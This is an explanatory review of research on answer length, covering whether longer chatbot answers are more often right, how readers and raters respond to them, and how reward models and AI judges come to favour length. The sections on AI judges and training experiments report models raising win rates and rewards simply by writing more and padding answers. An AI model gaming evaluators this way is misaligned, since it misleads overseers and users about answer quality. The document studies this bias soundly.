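| Question and evidence report | 660 | 668 | 0.50 |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant, but with over 5,700 answers in each condition, the experiment could detect even a tiny effect. The models were right 74% of the time on average without the report. A reader who learned only that an answer was longer than usual should have raised their confidence from 74% to roughly 75%.

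Extra words can also be a bad sign. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, and told them to reply as concisely as possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied "It is very large" instead of giving the correct answer, 3029.

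Zhang and colleagues use the term "verbosity compensation" for when a model is told to be brief but gives a reply that could be shorter without losing information. People ramble in a similar way when they are unsure. The table shows how much of the correct answer the replies contained, averaged over the 14 models.

| Questions about | Concise replies | Verbose replies |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 62.8% | 42.4% |
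| Facts spread over several documents | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| Books and film scripts | 39.0% | 29.7% |
| A fact in the middle of 30 documents | 54.6% | 45.3% |
| School and professional subjects | 65.8% | 53.1% |

This scoring favours verbose replies, because more words give a model more chances to include the right ones. Verbose replies still scored lower in 63 of the 70 published comparisons. GPT-4o's replies were verbose 29% of the time on average. The 50% given in the paper's abstract is the figure for books and film scripts alone.

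The models were also less certain when they wrote longer replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a model is unsure, no informative first word stands out, so it starts with a safe one, perhaps taken from the question, and needs more words to finish the sentence.

The study compares replies of up to three tokens with slightly longer ones, so it is weak evidence about a three-paragraph answer about a lease. In a smaller test, the models reasoned step by step, and a reply counted as verbose if any step had more than ten tokens. GPT-3.5's verbose replies again scored lower (56% against 81%), but this test used only 100 questions from each of two datasets.

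### Longer reasoning often precedes a wrong answer

The link between length and error is stronger in reasoning traces. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions. Trace length predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.73 (range 0.62 to 0.81) for one of them, OpenThinker2, and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones on four benchmarks, although many wrong answers had short traces and many right ones had long traces.

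Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training creates this link, but Althoubi (2026) disagrees in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Eight models answered 1,171 problems eight times each. On a set of 500 maths problems, the AUC of length averaged 0.87 for models that reasoned first and 0.88 for those that didn't. Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest figure, 0.93. Its longer solutions were more often wrong, and a user would see their full length because Gemma writes no separate trace.

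Althoubi thinks the type of question matters more. The AUC of length ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on maths problems with open-ended answers. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, close to what Devic and colleagues found. Maths solutions vary much more in length than answers to multiple-choice questions.

Lucky guesses also limit what length can reveal on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *K* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time. Its accuracy is then *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*. Nothing in the text can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a perfect clue has an AUC of only

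$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

The first term is the share of right answers that came from knowledge, which a perfect clue would always rank correctly. The second is the share that came from guessing, which the clue would rank correctly half the time. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of a set of hard four-option science questions, which implies that about 18% of its answers came from knowledge. No clue in its text could therefore have had an AUC above about 0.73.

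Devic and colleagues found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a trace predicted errors about as well as the trace's length did. But longer traces contain more of these words. For Qwen3 8B, Althoubi found that the count of hedging words had an AUC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 after removing the part that length could explain.

Readers would find these results hard to use because they would need to know how long a particular model's traces usually are for a particular kind of question. For all eight of Althoubi's models, the AUC of length was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other benchmarks than on the 500 maths problems. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different measure of uncertainty, also calls trace length inconsistent across models.

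Many chatbots also show only a summary of the trace, so users mainly notice the wait. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people rated slower replies as more thoughtful. If a long trace causes the delay, users may do better to treat the wait as a sign that the question was difficult for the model.

### Hard questions and wordy models

Longer answers can be wrong more often overall even if length doesn't help separate right from wrong answers to any single question. Suppose a model answers an easy question eight times, in 100 words each time, and is right seven times. It then answers a hard question eight times, in 300 words each time, and is right twice. If we pool all 16 answers, length predicts error with an AUC of 0.82. But within each question the AUC is 0.5, because the right and wrong answers are equally long.

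Devic and colleagues partly ruled out this explanation. They took 10,000 maths problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty and compared traces only within each difficulty level. Wrong answers still tended to have longer traces. But problems at the same level can differ a lot, so this isn't the same as comparing right and wrong answers to one problem. Althoubi's released data would allow that comparison, because they include the length and grade of all eight answers to each problem. The published AUCs, however, seem to pool answers across problems.

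Differences between models can mislead in the other direction. If a weak model writes 200 words and is right 40% of the time, while a strong one writes 400 words and is right 80%, long answers will be right twice as often as short ones across both models, even if length doesn't predict accuracy within either model. The radiology study seems to have pooled 34 models whose accuracy without the evidence report ranged from 37% to 88%, so its near-zero result could hide a link within some of the models.

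| Evidence | What it compares | AUC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Farajiamiri and colleagues | Answers to radiology questions, apparently across models | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Devic and colleagues | OpenThinker2's traces on different questions | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Althoubi, multiple choice | Each model's outputs on different questions | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Althoubi, open-ended maths | Each model's outputs on different questions | 0.76 to 0.97 |

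Differences between questions can still be useful to a reader. The tenant doesn't know whether a question about joint ownership is hard for a chatbot, and an unusually long answer might hint that it is. That would be a reason for less confidence, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants became more confident. None of these measurements supports a general rule that longer answers are more likely to be right, but they mostly come from exam-style questions, and ordinary requests for advice could be different.

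### Length that the question doesn't need

Sometimes a long answer reflects only a model's habits. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured this with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a short reply. It has 60 messages with no clear request (such as "42" or a row of dots), 126 simple factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of extra characters:

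$$\text{YapScore}_i=\max(0,\;L_i-B_i)$$

*L<sub>i</sub>* is the length of the model's reply, and *B<sub>i</sub>* is the length of the researchers' reply. For example, "George Orwell" (13 characters) is enough to answer who wrote *1984*, so a model that used 113 characters would score 100. The overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of the median scores for the three kinds of prompt.

Borisov and colleagues ranked 76 models available in December 2025. The table shows seven of them, with scores in extra characters.

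| Rank and model | YapIndex | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| 9. GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| 11. Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| 14. GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| 30. Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| 62. DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| 76. GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

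GPT-3.5, whose long explanations raised confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, was the least wordy model when nobody asked it to explain. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21 across 57 models). Small differences in rank mean little. For example, GPT-5.2's score has a margin of error of about ±17 characters, which covers several neighbouring ranks. The researchers who ranked the models also ran them without the hidden instructions that chat products often add, so users of those products may see different lengths. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the ranking.

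YapBench doesn't mark replies as right or wrong, because the researchers assumed that almost any model would get these questions right. So it can't show whether wordiness predicts errors. But one example in the paper shows how extra text can add an error to a correct answer. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then wrongly added that Pluto is larger, while giving Pluto's diameter as 2,377 km.

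Some of the extra text is useful. When Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica as the largest desert, it added that scientists define deserts by how little rain or snow they get. Someone who expected the Sahara would need that explanation, but YapBench counts it as excess.

### Asking for shorter answers

Asking a model for a short answer can make it less accurate, even if wrong answers tend to be longer. In tests that the company Giskard published in 2025, telling models to answer briefly made most of them less reliable on facts, and in the worst cases their resistance to hallucination (making false statements) fell by 20%. Giskard's explanation is that correcting a mistaken question takes space. If someone asks why Japan won the Second World War, a model needs a sentence or two to explain that Japan lost.

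This result is compatible with the others. Hard questions can lead to both longer answers and more errors, but shortening the answer doesn't make the question easier, and it may remove a correction or a step of working that the model needed. Zhang and colleagues told every model to be concise, so their study can't show whether that instruction caused errors.

Extra working can also lead to mistakes. Borisov and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Lee in which the answers to simple maths questions were already in the text. Models often calculated anyway and made mistakes that a direct answer would have avoided. The best length therefore depends on how much working or correction the question needs.

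### What users do after reading an answer

Conversation logs show how people respond to answers of different lengths outside an experiment. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to contribute. When the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of their messages.

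Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had a rate of about 71% or more, so the 28.7% figure doesn't mean that a typical user questions that share of answers. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

The logs offer little evidence about length. Biswas and Lin included each answer's word count in their statistical models so that hedges or links wouldn't seem to attract challenges merely because they appear in long answers, but they don't report the size or direction of its effect. When the models predicted whether a user would accept, check or challenge an answer, adding length and whether any of the text had been cut off for analysis raised the average AUC from 0.615 to 0.621.

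Length therefore added very little to the prediction. But the model already included features such as hedges and appeals to authority, which are more likely to appear in a long answer, so these may have captured some of the effect of length. A long answer may also look more authoritative but give the user more to dispute, and these two effects could cancel out.

Results for answers with a saved reasoning trace are similarly mixed. When an answer came with a trace, challenges were more common relative to acceptance in ShareChat (a ratio of 1.50) but less common in WildChat (0.86). The two collections differ in their models, their users and how they store traces, so the traces themselves may not explain either result.

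Even a clear link between answer length and user challenges wouldn't show what users believed. Suppose four tenants read the same three paragraphs about a lease. The first believes them and the second doesn't, but both close the chat without replying. The third has doubts and plans to call a solicitor, but asks the chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord in the meantime. The fourth believes the answer but asks "Are you sure?" out of habit. Biswas and Lin's method would leave out the first two because they sent no reply. It would count the third as accepting the answer and the fourth as checking it, although the fourth is more confident in it than the third.

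The labels are also imperfect. A language model assigned them, and a human reviewer who checked a sample agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. The researchers also didn't mark the chatbots' answers as right or wrong, so we can't tell from the logs whether users challenged the answers that were wrong.

In a 2024 paper, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Samia Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They found errors in 52% of the answers and judged 77% to be wordy. Participants in their user study still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, partly because they were comprehensive and well written. Participants also overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

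The error rate was measured on a much weaker generation of models. The study also didn't vary length on its own, so the polished style may have hidden the errors as much as the length did. People can also prefer an answer without believing it.

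## What preference data and reward models show about length

If raters tend to choose longer answers for any reason, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score answers higher just for being longer.

### How choices become scores

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give the version for language models, which in simpler notation is

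$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the scores of answers A and B. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. The difference *r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>* is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the rater chooses A. If 100 extra words add 0.2 to an answer's log-odds, 300 extra words add 0.6, which raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 65%.

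Training works in the other direction. It adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\text{loss}=-\sum\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$$

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers, and the one with 300 extra words wins 65% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons has the lowest loss when it scores the longer answer ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, higher than the shorter one. It therefore learns to add about 0.2 for every 100 extra words, although nobody asked the raters to reward length.

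The difference in scores may have several sources:

$$r_{\text{long}}-r_{\text{short}}=\text{apparent correctness}+\text{coverage}+\text{words alone}$$

A difference of 0.6 could arise because raters thought the longer answers were more likely to be right, because the longer answers covered more, or because raters simply like long text. The choices alone can't show which. If longer answers in the training data usually cover more, the reward model may also reward extra words that cover nothing new.

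### Which answers people choose

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used people's choices to train a model to write summaries. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), people's preference for the model's summaries shrank once the researchers controlled for length. The same paper cites Saito and colleagues' 2023 study of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of people's choices between chatbot replies.

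Oprea and Bâra (2026) reanalysed HH-RLHF, which contains about 169,000 pairs. The chosen text was longer by an average of 2.87 words, or 16 characters (956 versus 940), a bias they call consistent but modest. The difference is 1.7% of the average length, but that length appears to include the conversation before the reply, which is the same for both texts. The difference is therefore probably a larger share of the reply itself.

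The longer reply can also be chosen more often than a small average difference suggests. If the two replies in each pair differed by 30 words, an average difference of 2.87 words would mean the longer one was chosen about 55% of the time.

Reply length helped somewhat to predict people's choices. When Oprea and Bâra added it as an input to their best reward model, the model's AUC for telling chosen replies from rejected ones rose from 0.74 to 0.77. A score for toxic language raised it to 0.80.

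### Chatbot Arena's style control

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these votes into a ranking, with one strength score per model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site added length to the formula:

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z,\qquad z\propto\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

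The *β* terms are the models' strengths, the *L* terms are the lengths of their answers in tokens, and *γ* measures how much length matters. Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes it proportional, so 20 extra tokens count as 0.33 (20/60) between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 (20/1020) between answers of 500 and 520. The group added similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

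Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation of each feature, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of the time.

The table shows how five models' ranks changed, including ties.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
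|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS concluded from the coefficients that length was the dominant style factor, but the changes in rank support this less clearly. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it up eight. Length and formatting also overlap, since long answers tend to have more lists and headings. When the formula left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

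The analysis is also observational, as LMSYS points out. Writing out the steps of a solution may make an answer both longer and better, so controlling for length could unfairly lower a model's rating. Other features of style may also be confounded with length. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later Arena analysis by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added controls for emojis and emotional tone.

### When an AI model is the judge

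Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model judge the answers instead. One such test, AlpacaEval, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The judge is also based on GPT-4 Turbo, and a model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that a model could raise its win rate a lot just by writing more. They told models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, then calculated win rates with and without a correction for length.

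| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Before the correction, Claude 2.1 was level with the older GPT-4 when both had the standard instructions. Asking Claude, but not GPT-4, for detail gave Claude a lead of almost nine points.

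The correction estimates how three things affect the judge's choice: which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and the difference in length. The length term is

$$\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\right)$$

*L<sub>m</sub>* and *L<sub>b</sub>* are the lengths of the tested model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference, and *φ* is the strength of the effect. The tanh function levels off, so the second standard deviation of extra length adds only about a quarter as much as the first. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

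Across 38 models, correcting AlpacaEval's scores for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, it suggests that AlpacaEval's AI judge favoured long answers more than Arena's voters did. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its rankings still reflected any preference its voters had for length. If the judge had shared that preference to the same degree, correcting only AlpacaEval's scores should have made the two rankings less alike.

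AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because they had found similar biases in people and AI judges. The difference between the two may have emerged later, as developers tuned models to do well on the test. The effect of the later length correction is consistent with this, since it lowered the ranks of preference-trained open models more than those of any other group.

A high score from an AI judge doesn't necessarily mean a model is better in other ways. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment (how well models behave as people intend).

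### More information or just more words?

An AI judge that favours long answers may be responding to the information in them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues that explains length bias by separating an answer's desirability from its information density. On this view, adding words matters mainly when it changes one of the two. Similarly, in research on political persuasion, the number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

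Length and quality are also hard to separate in test sets for reward models. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), short answers are more common among rejected texts than chosen ones. According to the paper, this need not be a bias, because long-form requests often call for detail. Many of the chosen answers came from proprietary models, while the rejected ones came mostly from smaller models. If stronger models write both longer and better answers, the chosen answers will be longer even when length plays no part in the choice.

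### Does length still affect recent reward models?

The effect of length looks moderate in recent reward models. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a training set by having GPT-4o write several answers to each prompt and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 pick the best. In a check of 5,000 prompts with five answers each, the chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The reward model chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time.

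Yin and colleagues conclude that length was not the dominant factor, which seems right, but the longest of five answers won about 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. If the other four were evenly matched, each would win 17.3% of the time, and the longest would beat any one of them in about 64% of two-way choices. This is almost as large as the effect of 300 extra words in the earlier example. However, the longest answer may also have been better, and a reward model made these choices, so they provide little direct evidence about people.

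Fein and colleagues tested how length affects the scores of five reward models when correctness is held fixed. Each model scored pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. The correct ones came in a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a verbose version, averaging 477. A language model wrote the verbose version by adding explanation and context to the concise one. A reward model unaffected by length would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with either version.

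The last two columns of the table show the correlation between an answer's length and its score. The first pools answers to many different prompts from a broad benchmark. The second measures the correlation among 64 answers to the same everyday request, then averages it over 512 requests.

| Reward model | Chose correct answer, concise | Chose correct answer, verbose | Length and score, pooled | Length and score, same request |
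|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of about the same length. It chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was verbose, but this seems to be because of the length, and it would presumably have chosen verbose incorrect solutions about as often. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and AllenAI's model chose the incorrect solution in 44% of those cases.

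Fein and colleagues think the newer reward models overcorrect because their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. But the rewriting may also have made the solutions worse. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, wrote the verbose versions and could have introduced mistakes or clumsy repetition that justified the newer models' lower scores.

The newer models give lower scores to a maths solution stretched to almost three times its length, but most still give slightly higher scores to longer answers to everyday requests. In the pooled comparison, all five models scored longer answers higher, though this could partly reflect the kinds of question that get long answers, because the comparison mixes different prompts. When answers to the same request were compared, four of the five models still scored longer answers slightly higher, while AllenAI's scored them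 slightly lower. On maths problems, the same kind of comparison gave correlations between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models and 0.30 for DeBERTa.

### Removing the effect of length

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of length from these reward models. They found the direction in each model's internal activity that separated verbose solutions from concise ones, and subtracted it before the model calculated a score. AllenAI's model then chose 76% of the verbose correct solutions, up from 56%, while DeBERTa's share fell to 47%, about chance.

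They then had each reward model pick the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems. DeBERTa's picks were right 36.4% of the time with the correction, up from 32.8% without it. The accuracy of the four newer models changed by no more than 0.2 points. DeBERTa's bias towards longer solutions had evidently led it to pick some wrong answers.

Other corrections have had mixed results. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) says that a method by Huang and colleagues raised the average benchmark score of 33 reward models by 3.11. But when Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same request, they found that the method moved Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's correlation between length and score further from zero, from 0.09 to −0.23.

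According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Bu and colleagues tested two other corrections in 2025. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they also made the reward models worse overall at predicting people's choices. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people favoured the longer response. Some requests need a long answer, and a correction that ignores this can penalise the better response.

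Extra words can also lower a score. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with incorrect answers that had no preface. On average, the reward models chose the correct answer 22.6 points less often than when neither answer had the preface. The hedge's meaning evidently mattered more than the length it added. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments also responded more strongly to stated certainty than to length.

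### Preferring an answer is different from believing it

A reader can find a long answer more thorough without thinking it more likely to be right, and someone in a hurry might choose a short answer but feel less sure of it. A vote on Chatbot Arena records only which answer the voter chose. Voters who can't check the answers may choose the one that seems more likely to be right, so some votes probably reflect a belief that the answer is correct, but the data don't show how many.

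Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 choices from at least 736 clinicians, who compared pairs of AI answers to medical questions without knowing which model had written each answer. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, and a score of −1 or below counted as a failure.

Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS 120B to the other models, but 18.4% of its accuracy ratings were failures, compared with 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second. Llama 3.3 70B had no accuracy failures but ranked second to last. These comparisons are weak evidence because the models didn't all answer the same questions. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, which were especially difficult.

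In a study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians chose between two answers. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, and the preferred answers tended to be longer. Clinicians therefore seem to choose answers partly for reasons other than accuracy, even though they are qualified to judge it.

These results don't separate length from completeness. Completeness matters in medicine because an answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous, so a clinician who chooses the more complete answer isn't just responding to style. The results also may not apply to people without expertise. A clinician can notice that an answer is thorough and still mark it as inaccurate, but the tenant has no separate way to judge accuracy and may treat thoroughness as a sign of it.

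In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. They may have cared more about length than truth, or they may have missed the errors, in which case they would also have believed the false answers.

None of these studies varied length alone and measured both preference and belief. Steyvers and colleagues measured how likely people thought an answer was to be correct, while HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena record which answer people preferred. An experiment could compare a short version of each answer with a padded version that makes the same claims and an equally long version that covers more. One group of readers would choose between pairs of versions. Another group would see only one version of each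 answer and estimate the probability that it was right, so that choosing a favourite couldn't influence their estimates. If the first group preferred the padded version but the second was equally confident in the short and padded ones, then people can like extra words without taking them as a sign that an answer is correct.

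## Training experiments and the question of a self-reinforcing loop

If reward models score longer answers higher, training a chatbot on those scores should make its answers longer. The idea of a self-reinforcing loop combines three claims that need different evidence: that people like long answers, that training chatbots produces them, and that people then come to expect even longer ones.

The inheritance claim is that a model trained on raters' choices picks up their bias toward longer answers. The accumulation claim is that answers keep getting longer if developers repeat the training, starting each round from the result of the last. The escalation claim is that reading long answers strengthens people's preference for length, so later ratings are more biased toward it than earlier ones. Only escalation is self-reinforcing in the strict sense, because inheritance and accumulation require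 only a fixed preference for length, applied once or many times.

### How a small preference can add hundreds of words

Preference training usually pursues a high average reward while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of itself from before the training. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the standard formula for the ideal result:

$$\pi^{*}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

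Here *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the reference model gives answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward for that answer, and *π*\*(*y*) is its probability after training. A small *β* means a small penalty for moving away from the reference.

Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Suppose also that each word adds *w* to the reward, and that nothing else in the reward depends on length. The probability of length *L* after training is then

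$$p(L)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{wL}{\beta}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\left(L-\mu-w\sigma^2/\beta\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean is higher by *wσ*²/*β*. If *σ* is 80 words, *w* is 0.002 (the 0.2 per 100 words in the earlier example) and *β* is 0.05, the mean rises by 0.002 × 6,400 / 0.05, or 256 words, so answers that averaged 300 words would average 556.

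The change in length is large compared with the preference behind it. With *w* at 0.002, raters would choose a 556-word answer over an equally good 300-word one only about 63% of the time. But each extra word raises an answer's probability relative to the reference model by about 4%, which compounds to a factor of about 55 over 100 words. The rise in length also depends on the starting spread, and would be only 64 words if *σ* were 40 words.

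If the trained model becomes the reference for another round, average length rises by another 256 words. After *n* rounds, the total rise is *nwσ*²/*β*, the same as from a single round with *β* divided by *n*. Repeating the training therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model. For the increases to escalate, *w* must grow from round to round. It could also shrink if people tire of long answers.

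| Raters' taste for length (*w*) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 300 words | 556 | 812 | 1,068 |
| Grows by half after each round | 300 words | 556 | 940 | 1,516 |
| Halves after each round | 300 words | 556 | 684 | 748 |

All three rows are the same after one round, so comparing a model before and after a single round of training can't show whether escalation occurs. Faster growth in later rounds wouldn't prove escalation, because if the spread of lengths widens as answers get longer, the rise per round grows even when *w* stays the same.

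### Training on length alone

The classic evidence for inheritance comes from *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a target length.

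Simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After training with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After training on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

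Training on length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement. Singhal and colleagues also compared answers of similar length from before and after ordinary training. In this comparison, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, so almost all of the WebGPT gain came from writing longer answers.

However, the extra words alone don't explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the model trained only on length wrote 18 more tokens than the starting model, yet it did almost as well as the one that wrote 130 more. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text (141 tokens) but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptively. Without that penalty, the win rate for training only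 on length fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The reward models also seem to have exaggerated the bias in their training data. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and relied heavily on a few easy ones, in which the longer answer was usually the preferred one.

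Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked well on Stack. The trained model wrote shorter answers (148 tokens) than the model it started from, and it beat the ordinarily trained model in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the reward model still strongly favoured longer answers after balancing. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing.

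These results are for small models from 2023. Fein and colleagues tested newer reward models and found that length and reward were only weakly related among answers to the same everyday request, so *w* is probably small. Even a small *w* can change length a lot if *β* is also small.

### Repeated rounds

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated training directly. In each round, a reward model chose the better of two answers to each question, and the language model trained on those choices. The trained model then became the reference for the next round. The researchers trained one version with a length penalty from the second round onwards and another without any penalty. The table shows answer lengths on AlpacaEval, in characters.

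| | Average length | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, no penalty yet | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 3, never penalised | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Round 3, penalised from round 2 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

Without a penalty, answers grew by about 680 characters in the first round and by about 1,770 per round in the next two. The faster growth can't be escalation, because the researchers used the same reward model to choose answers in every round. However, the first round used ready-made answers from a dataset instead of the model's own, and the researchers tuned *β* separately for each round. Either difference could explain the faster growth, as could a widening spread of lengths.

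Liu and colleagues describe the very long answers as repetitive and needlessly complex. A printed answer about why people can see the moon by day contains the false statement that the moon is "always in the sky during the day".

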